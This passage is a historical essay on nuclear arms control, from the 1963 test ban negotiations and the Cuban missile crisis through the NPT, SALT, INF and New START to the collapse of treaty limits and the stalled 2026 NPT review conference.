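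The Soviet Union had achieved a small breakout by resuming tests before the United States was ready. Its first test had a yield of at least 100 kilotons, while the first American test, two weeks later, yielded 2.6 kilotons. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. American commanders remembered how unprepared they had been, and two years later they would support a treaty only if the United States stayed ready to resume testing.

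Diplomacy continued, however, and in November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, with an indefinite moratorium underground and no inspections. The United States and Britain rejected another moratorium without inspections. On August 27, 1962, they proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests, with inspections, and one banning tests only in the same three environments. Moscow rejected both, but the second, offered two months before the missile crisis, was a draft of the eventual treaty.

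### October 1962

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He imposed a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks the superpowers were closer to nuclear war than ever before, while their leaders had no quick way to talk.

Khrushchev's letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on October 26, and the State Department passed it to the White House about eleven and a half hours later. The letter vaguely suggested that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. By the next morning, Khrushchev had publicly demanded that America also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. An introduction to the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, the recordings of Kennedy's crisis advisers, describes their confusion over which message was the real offer.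 On October 28, Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy explained in his reply, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), that he was answering the broadcast because the official text had not reached him.

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled events. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's permission. The Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin (1962), reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that the president's brother told him that night that the American military was demanding to "respond to fire with fire." The same day, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East while collecting debris from Soviet nuclear tests, and both sides sent up fighters. American crews also dropped practice depth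 charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

A private bargain helped end the crisis. Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, that the United States could remove its missiles from Turkey in four or five months but could not say so publicly, because NATO had approved their deployment. Khrushchev set out these terms in writing in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). The Americans did not want a written record. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding on October 30, provided nobody linked it to Cuba. His own record, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for The Secretary of State* (1962), shows how little trust there was. When Dobrynin assured him that Moscow would never publish the correspondence, he replied that Moscow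 had also denied any intention of putting missiles in Cuba.

The missiles left Turkey by the end of April 1963. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the concession was "symbolic" because the missiles were obsolete, according to the National Security Archive. The crisis had ended with concessions on both sides, but because both governments kept the bargain secret, Americans believed for years that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down.

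### Three inspections or seven?

Both leaders raised arms control in the messages that ended the crisis. Kennedy wrote that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger." On December 19 Khrushchev told him that, with Cuba settled, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He offered to accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory.

Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer on the number of inspections. The US negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who understood him to say that two to four would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide supported him. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, corrected the figure and pointed out that the United States had already lowered its demand from between 12 and 20.

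The American figures came from a rule of thumb. In 1960 officials had proposed inspecting a fifth of unexplained tremors above a certain size. That meant about 20 inspections a year, which implies about 100 tremors a year. The table shows the chance of catching a cheater if inspectors choose among 100 tremors at random and always recognize a test when they visit the site.

| Inspections a year | If one of the tremors is a secret test | If ten of them are |
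|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Even 20 inspections would probably miss a single test. But a country usually needs several tests to develop a weapon, and a government might not accept a one-in-two chance of exposure. Inspectors could also improve their odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Senior American officials had accepted since 1959 that a "reasonable level of deterrence" was enough.

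Better science reduced the number of inspections needed. By mid-1962 Project VELA, an American research program on detection, had found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than the Air Force had estimated. If there were 35 unexplained tremors instead of 100, seven inspections would cover a fifth of them, the same share that 20 would have covered under the higher estimate. Kennedy and Macmillan asked for seven in their joint letter of April 15, 1963, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). They said the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve."

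They also suggested setting a total for several years, so that a country could use its inspections more flexibly. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report of the time, put the figure at 30 inspections over seven years. Khrushchev's three a year would have come to 21 over the same period. Kennedy had authorized his negotiators to settle for five a year, but the Soviet side refused to discuss any number above three.

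The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number first and the details later, while Western leaders wanted to know what an inspection would involve before they accepted fewer. They also disagreed about inspections outside earthquake zones, where a tremor would be especially suspicious but might be near a secret base. Another dispute was over where to put "black boxes," automatic seismic stations that needed no foreign staff. Khrushchev agreed to move two to places Kennedy preferred, but Kennedy's scientists thought black boxes could not replace inspections.

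Khrushchev believed that inspectors would be spies. In July 1962 the departing US ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, wrote that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles," according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian. Khrushchev had some grounds for suspicion. Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and later that year the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer passing missile secrets to the West. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position." In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

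### The speech and the hotline

The Geneva negotiations were stuck, but Kennedy and Khrushchev kept writing to each other privately. The American editor Norman Cousins, who had met secretly with Khrushchev, also tried to get them past the argument over numbers. Cousins influenced the speech Kennedy gave at American University on June 10, 1963.

In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to reconsider their attitudes toward the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He praised Russian achievements and recalled that at least 20 million Soviet people had died in the Second World War. He described a cycle in which "new weapons beget counter-weapons," much like the one in Richardson's model. He said even the most hostile nations would keep agreements that were in their own interest, so his case for a treaty did not depend on friendship.

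Kennedy also announced high-level talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The promise required little sacrifice, because an American series of atmospheric tests had ended the previous November, but Khrushchev could check whether Kennedy kept it. In July, Khrushchev told Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt," according to another *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian.

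The hotline agreement came ten days after the speech. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the idea to 1958, when it made no progress. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, says both superpowers proposed better communication between leaders in the months before the crisis, but the Soviet Union made its proposal part of a program for complete disarmament. In December 1962 the United States suggested several measures that the two countries could adopt separately, including a direct link, and Moscow agreed to the link.

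The agreement the two governments signed in Geneva on June 20 is mostly about equipment. Under the text in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each country would supply the other with four sets of teletype machines. Moscow would send messages in Russian and Washington in English, with a radio circuit as a backup for the cable. Each government also had to ensure that messages reached its leader promptly. The link opened on August 30 and carried only written text, despite the popular image of a red telephone. The historian Bernd Greiner told DW in *Ukraine war* that one advantage was that nobody could tap it.

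The hotline, a confidence-building measure, let the American and Soviet leaders exchange warnings quickly during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, but it did not guarantee calm. Miller notes that Soviet messages warned that the superpowers might clash.

### Ten days in Moscow

Khrushchev announced the decisive change in a speech in East Berlin on July 2. He accused the West of using inspections as a cover for intelligence work and called for a ban on nuclear tests in the three environments that needed no inspections. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

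Kennedy sent the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman, and Macmillan sent his science minister, Lord Hailsham. Their instructions were to try for a complete ban first and fall back on the partial one. At their first meeting, on July 15, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared Western promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. They then agreed to discuss the partial ban.

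Because the treaty left out underground tests, no one had to visit Soviet territory to check compliance. Each side could rely on national technical means, a state's own instruments for watching a rival from outside. These already worked well for tests in the air. American acoustic sensors had picked up the Soviet test of September 1, 1961, almost immediately, and aircraft could collect radioactive debris outside Soviet borders. The treaty therefore provides for no inspections, control posts or international organization.

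The negotiators started from the Western draft of August 1962 and made few changes. The Americans dropped a clause allowing nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. In return, the Soviets accepted a right to withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty endangered a country's supreme interests. The Americans were thinking of Chinese tests, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would not let the text mention nuclear explosions as a reason to leave. He eventually agreed to sign without the non-aggression pact. The treaty also prohibits underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

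The three delegations initialed the text on July 25, ten days after the talks opened, and their foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on August 5. France, which had its own bomb, and China, which was close to building one, refused to join.

### Winning over the Senate

Kennedy still needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's top military officers, could have defeated the treaty. In April they had argued that the United States could stay ahead only by testing "in all environments." Kennedy won them over by promising continued underground tests, better monitoring of Soviet tests and readiness to resume atmospheric tests if the treaty failed. The last promise led to a standing program of laboratories, ships and aircraft that cost $1.6 billion to $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993.

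The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, attacked the treaty, as did Republicans on the far right. But the public favored it, and Kennedy lobbied doubtful Republicans and sent several senators to the signing. On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, above the 66 it needed, and it took effect on October 10. By then American officials were preparing larger underground tests.

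### Did the crisis cause the treaty?

A popular history article, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, calls the missile crisis "a major impetus" for the test-ban talks. The letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev support this, because both men treated the end of the crisis as a reason to try again. The hotline shows the influence of the crisis most clearly, because it addressed a problem the crisis had exposed, and Moscow accepted it as a standalone measure only afterwards.

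The link to the test ban is less direct. The crisis did not settle the argument over inspections, which was as bitter in March 1963 as it had been the year before. Earlier crises had also set arms control back. The U-2 affair wrecked the Paris summit, and the testing moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis. The Cuban crisis may have had a different effect because it brought both leaders much closer to a war that neither wanted, but a frightened government can also decide that it needs more weapons.

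The Limited Test Ban Treaty became possible when Khrushchev agreed to let underground tests continue. He had refused in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and was still refusing in late spring 1963. A good account of the treaty has to explain why he changed his mind early that summer.

Fear of fallout helps to explain why the treaty covered atmospheric tests, but the public had been alarmed since 1954, and governments had resumed those tests in 1961 anyway. Khrushchev told Harriman in July that a test ban would only satisfy people that nobody would contaminate the air further, and that the arms race would go on. Burr and Montford cite an official American study from 2001 that supports the public's fear, tentatively linking more than 11,000 deaths to fallout from the tests of the 1950s.

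Improvements in detection explain even less of the change. Better detection led the West to cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven, but the treaty provides for none. It relies on methods for detecting atmospheric tests that the Geneva experts had judged effective in 1958. Their work, and the five years of drafting that followed, mainly explain why the negotiators could finish in ten days once their leaders had agreed.

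The military balance made a partial ban easier to accept than a complete one. Khrushchev didn't want inspectors to see how weak his missile forces were, so he preferred a treaty without them. The Americans thought they were ahead and could stay ahead with underground tests. A ban was also easier to accept because both countries had just finished large test series, with more than 200 explosions between them in 1961 and 1962, and had learned much of what they wanted to know. Khrushchev told Harriman that there had been enough tests and that more were hardly necessary.

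The Soviet Union's long quarrel with China over ideology and leadership of the communist world fits the timing best. In July 1963, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for talks that went very badly. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the test ban talks, Harriman offered "a logical theory" on July 18 that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign to isolate China. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account when China tested its first bomb.

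Kennedy worried about China too. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese program. Khrushchev showed no interest and said China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. If he meant it, he was more interested in embarrassing Beijing than in stopping its weapons program.

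These causes were connected to the crisis. Chinese leaders had publicly attacked Khrushchev for retreating from Cuba, which deepened the quarrel and gave him more reason to show that coexistence with the West brought results. The crisis also probably helped keep both leaders writing to each other through a discouraging spring. Without the crisis, the superpowers might still have signed a partial ban, because each had proposed a version before October 1962 and they still differed only on whether underground tests could continue. The hotline, proposed without success in 1958, might have been delayed until another scare.

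## What did the nuclear treaties limit, and what did they leave free?

After the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the superpowers kept testing nuclear weapons underground. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 2,056 tests by all countries since 1945, and more than 1,450 of them came after 1963. The world averaged 32 tests a year up to 1963 and 44 a year from 1964 through 1996. France and China, which had refused to sign, kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

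The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, and with them most of the fallout. But governments could still develop new warheads by testing underground. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, which was enough for most of the warheads either side wanted.

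Regular testing continued until the end of the Cold War. Moscow declared a moratorium in 1991 and Washington in 1992, and in 1996 governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it. It is still not in force because it requires ratification by nine more countries, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996. By 1996 the United States and Russia had already conducted 1,745 tests between them, so they had less to learn from another.

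The arsenals also kept growing after the first treaties. The Soviet stockpile peaked at around 40,000 warheads in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Russia*. Declassified figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) show that the American stockpile peaked much earlier.

| Year | US warheads | Event |
|---|---|---|
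| 1963 | 28,133 | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1967 | 31,255 | US peak |
| 1972 | 26,516 | First treaties limiting missiles and missile defenses |
| 1974 | 28,537 | Missiles with several warheads enter service in large numbers |
| 1987 | 23,575 | INF Treaty |
| 1991 | 19,008 | START I signed |
| 1992 | 13,708 | Short-range weapons withdrawn without a treaty |
| 2010 | 5,066 | New START signed |
| 2023 | 3,748 | Latest official figure |

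The American stockpile shrank by more than 5,000 warheads between 1967 and 1971, before any treaty limited weapons, and then grew by 2,000 in the two years after the first such treaty. The explanation lies in what each agreement counted.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, limits who may have nuclear weapons. It recognizes as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, members may share in civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for this and no limit on how many weapons they may keep.

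The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that non-nuclear members keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody removes any between visits. For two decades they inspected mostly sites that countries had declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret enrichment program while inspectors visited its declared facilities, and the world learned the extent of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

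India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Even so, there are nine nuclear powers today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared there would be by the 1970s. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that more than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, and that almost all of them stopped. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

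The NPT was only one reason nuclear weapons didn't spread further. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to end their programs. But the treaty made a secret program riskier, and it gave governments some assurance that their neighbors were not building bombs either. The superpowers agreed on it easily because other countries made most of the sacrifices.

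### Missile defense and the change in Moscow

The superpowers found it harder to limit themselves. In 1967, Kosygin rejected McNamara's appeal to give up missile defenses. He saw no danger in a system that protected Soviet cities, and wanted to limit offensive missiles instead.

McNamara argued that even a modest missile defense helps the side that strikes first. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and an attacker destroys 900 of them on the ground. The remaining 100 could still devastate the attacker, which is a good reason not to attack. But if the attacker had 100 interceptors that never missed, it could stop all 100. The same interceptors would be nearly useless against all 1,000 missiles, so they would help their owner far more if it struck first. In a crisis, each government may therefore fear that the other will attack.

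By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, Soviet negotiators were ready to limit defenses, and they later proposed a treaty on defenses alone. Some Soviet scientists had accepted the American argument for limiting them. The system around Moscow was also too small to cope with missiles carrying several warheads and decoys. The United States, with better radars and computers, had begun its own defense program, which survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. The Soviet Union had also been catching up in long-range missiles and now had a large deterrent that American interceptors might weaken. The American argument probably mattered, but Moscow changed its position only as its interests changed.

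The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States finished one site in North Dakota and shut it down within months. By limiting their defenses, the two governments accepted mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither could attack without being destroyed in return.

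The treaty also survived a violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989 and tore it down.

### Launchers frozen, warheads free

On the same day in 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles, usually called SALT I. It froze the number of launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes in submarines, at roughly what each country had or was building. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors.

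SALT I did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and it allowed new missiles to replace old ones in the same launchers. The United States had begun to deploy multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The table shows the result for American missiles in the late 1970s.

| Missile | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads on each | Total |
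|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II and Minuteman II | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Poseidon | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| All | 1,710 | | about 7,270 |

The number of launchers had not changed since 1967, but the missiles could now hit more than four times as many targets. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Its largest missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, so 308 of these missiles could deliver more than 3,000.

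MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. If an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile in its silo, it has to fire two single-warhead missiles to destroy one. With ten warheads on each missile, it can destroy five missiles for each one it fires.

The negotiators knew about MIRVs. In 1970 the United States offered a ban on testing and deploying them but required on-site inspection, which it expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union offered a ban on making and deploying them but not on testing, so that it could catch up with American technology. Neither side was likely to accept the other's offer. The United States did not want to give up its lead. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later regretted not thinking harder about the consequences.

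SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, would have capped each country at 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with a lower limit for those with MIRVs. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The treaty never took effect, but both countries mostly observed its limits until 1986. According to Our World in Data, the explosive power that nuclear states could deliver in a first strike peaked at more than 15,000 megatons in the early 1980s.

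### Destroying missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It was the first treaty to abolish an entire class of nuclear missiles. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, watched the missiles being blown up, crushed or burned, and continuously monitored the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

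Ronald Reagan had proposed such a ban in 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds of the missiles aimed at Europe and the United States had not yet deployed any. Moscow refused, and walked out of the talks when American missiles arrived in Western Europe in 1983. The new missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain, because some could reach its territory in about ten minutes. But Moscow accepted intrusive inspection and an unequal cut only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce tension with the West and the burden of military spending.

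The INF Treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it did not require either side to destroy warheads. The nuclear parts could go back into storage or into other weapons. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) points out that arms control agreements traditionally ignored stored and short-range warheads.

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. It took effect only in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to give up the weapons on their territory. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, including some in which inspectors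 chose a missile and counted its warheads.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, Russia's last declaration under New START, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. That was one warhead below the limit. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimate Russia's whole usable stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, so New START limited little more than a third of it. The rest are warheads in storage and about 1,800 for short-range use. The United States also has a large reserve. A country with warheads in storage and spare room on its missiles can attempt a breakout much faster than one that has to build new weapons.

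### A ban that nobody could check

The worst treaty violation of the period involved biological rather than nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

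Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West grasped the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

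Satellites were little help because a vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory, and a small team can do in one building what would take a long row of silos in a missile program. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, but Moscow had no way to be sure of that without inspections. The lack of verification allowed the Soviets to cheat and gave them an excuse for it.

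### Would it have happened anyway?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that arms control fails just when states need it, because enemies that might go to war will not accept limits that matter. By the time states will accept such limits, they are no longer likely to fight. On this view, treaties mostly record what governments had already decided to do.

Much of the record supports Gray. McNamara had settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles years before SALT I froze the American total. The largest yearly cut in the American stockpile, 28% between 1991 and 1992, came before START I took effect. It followed promises that President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev made in the fall of 1991, without a treaty or verification, to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons. The American stockpile fell by another 43% between 2003 and 2007, while a brief treaty signed in Moscow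 in 2002 limited deployed warheads but did not require the United States to scrap any. Government officials often credit arms control agreements for the worldwide fall from about 70,300 warheads in 1986, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) reply in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the great majority of it happened in the 1990s. The simplest explanation is that the Cold War had ended.

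Defenders of the treaties can point to limits that changed what governments did. The Soviet Union took missile tubes out of more than a dozen submarines to make room for new ones under SALT I. Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed," but in 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over the limit. The United States built only one of up to 12 planned missile defense sites, although Congress was already losing interest in the program.

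The treaties also let each government know more about its rival's arsenal. During the missile gap, American officials had imagined hundreds of Soviet missiles, whereas under New START they received Russian figures twice a year and could send inspectors to check them. A government that knows its rival's numbers doesn't have to plan for the worst case. This weakens Gray's argument, because what a state would have done "anyway" depends partly on what it expects from its rival. He is mostly right about the size of the arsenals, which followed politics more than treaties, but he underrates predictability, which matters most to states that still distrust each other.

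### When limits held

Four conditions help explain which limits lasted: rough parity between the rivals, mutual vulnerability, weapons each side could count, and a ban on something neither side badly wanted. The table leaves out vulnerability, which mainly concerns missile defense.

| Agreement | Were the rivals roughly equal? | Could each side count or detect what it banned? | Did either side give up much? | What happened |
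|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | No | Yes | Little | The signatories kept to it |
| NPT | No, by design | Partly | Non-nuclear states gave up an option | Most members kept to it |
| ABM Treaty | Yes | Yes | Little | Lasted 30 years |
| SALT I | Yes | Yes, launchers | Little | Limits held, but warheads multiplied |
| INF Treaty | Overall, but not in these missiles | Yes, with inspectors | The Soviet Union did | Lasted about 30 years |
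| Biological Weapons Convention | Unknown | No | The Soviet Union would have | Secret Soviet program |
| New START | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Little | Limits held for most of its term |

Parity seems to have mattered most for caps on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union would not freeze its force while it was far behind, and talks became serious only as it caught up. The two arsenals were never identical. The United States had more warheads on its long-range missiles in the 1970s, while the Soviet Union had more launchers, and the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) notes that total Soviet explosive power was considerably higher late in the Cold War. Because each side led on some measure, each government could tell its critics that it had not accepted the worse deal. But the test ban and the NPT show that unequal states can also agree, if the weaker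 side expects to gain something else, such as security from its neighbors.

Agreements were harder to reach without mutual vulnerability. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space. The two countries still signed START I while the American program was running, but by then many Soviet scientists doubted that the defenses would work, so the Soviet Union did not expect to lose its deterrent.

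Being able to count the weapons was close to essential, as the Soviet biological program shows. Bush and Gorbachev's 1991 promises are a partial exception. Both countries withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without inspections, though Western officials never learned exactly how many Russia kept. The promises worked when neither government feared an attack and the Soviet government had its own reason to bring its warheads home before the country broke up. Counting also isn't enough, because detecting a violation doesn't force the violator to stop. Moscow tore down the Krasnoyarsk radar only after six years, when it wanted better relations.

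The INF Treaty is the clearest exception to the rule that states give up only weapons they hardly want. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including modern ones it had spent heavily to build, because Mikhail Gorbachev had changed his mind about what made the country safe. Such deep cuts are possible, but the Cold War record gives little reason to expect them while both governments still see the rivalry the same way. In that situation, rivals mostly agreed to stop at the level they had reached and shifted the competition to whatever the agreement did not limit.

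### The treaties come apart

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defenses against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with MIRVs. In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty because Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile and would not destroy it. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped sharing data, though it said it would stay within the treaty's limits.

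New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that Trump turned down Russian President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while both sides talked. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that a Kremlin spokesman complained about the delay in late September.

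China's growing arsenal makes parity much harder to define. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, 20 more than a year earlier, and already had more launchers for land-based long-range missiles than either Russia or the United States. Suppose Washington wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Moscow wants at least as many as Washington. If Russia matched the United States, Russia and China together would have more warheads than the United States, so no set of numbers could satisfy both governments while China has any. China also has little reason to accept a cap, since a freeze would leave it with about a sixth of the American stockpile.

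Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear rivals. It sees the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's buildup as key obstacles to extending New START. Mutual vulnerability is also in question again because in January 2025 Trump announced a much larger missile defense system, which he calls the Golden Dome.

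Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association notes that their countries, along with Britain and France, made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022, and that the five have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. By December, no negotiations on limits had begun.

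The end of New START has not yet produced a race on the scale of the 1960s, partly because of delays in building new missiles. Kristensen and Korda report that America's new land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget, and that Russia's new heavy missile is more than eight years behind schedule. Loading stored warheads onto existing missiles would be quicker, and outsiders would find it harder to notice now that the treaty's official figures on deployed forces have stopped. The world's usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, to roughly 9,745, though part of the increase comes from better estimates of Russian forces. The total including retired warheads, 12,187, is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

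The halt in testing is also less secure. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that American statements about preparing for nuclear tests threatened the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). American officials suspect China of testing in secret. According to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026), the suspected method is to set off the explosion in a cavity that muffles the shock, as Albert Latter described in 1959. The United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize such a test.

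The NPT remains in force, but its members can no longer agree on how to carry it out. They meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to adopt a final document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the dispute centered on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime."

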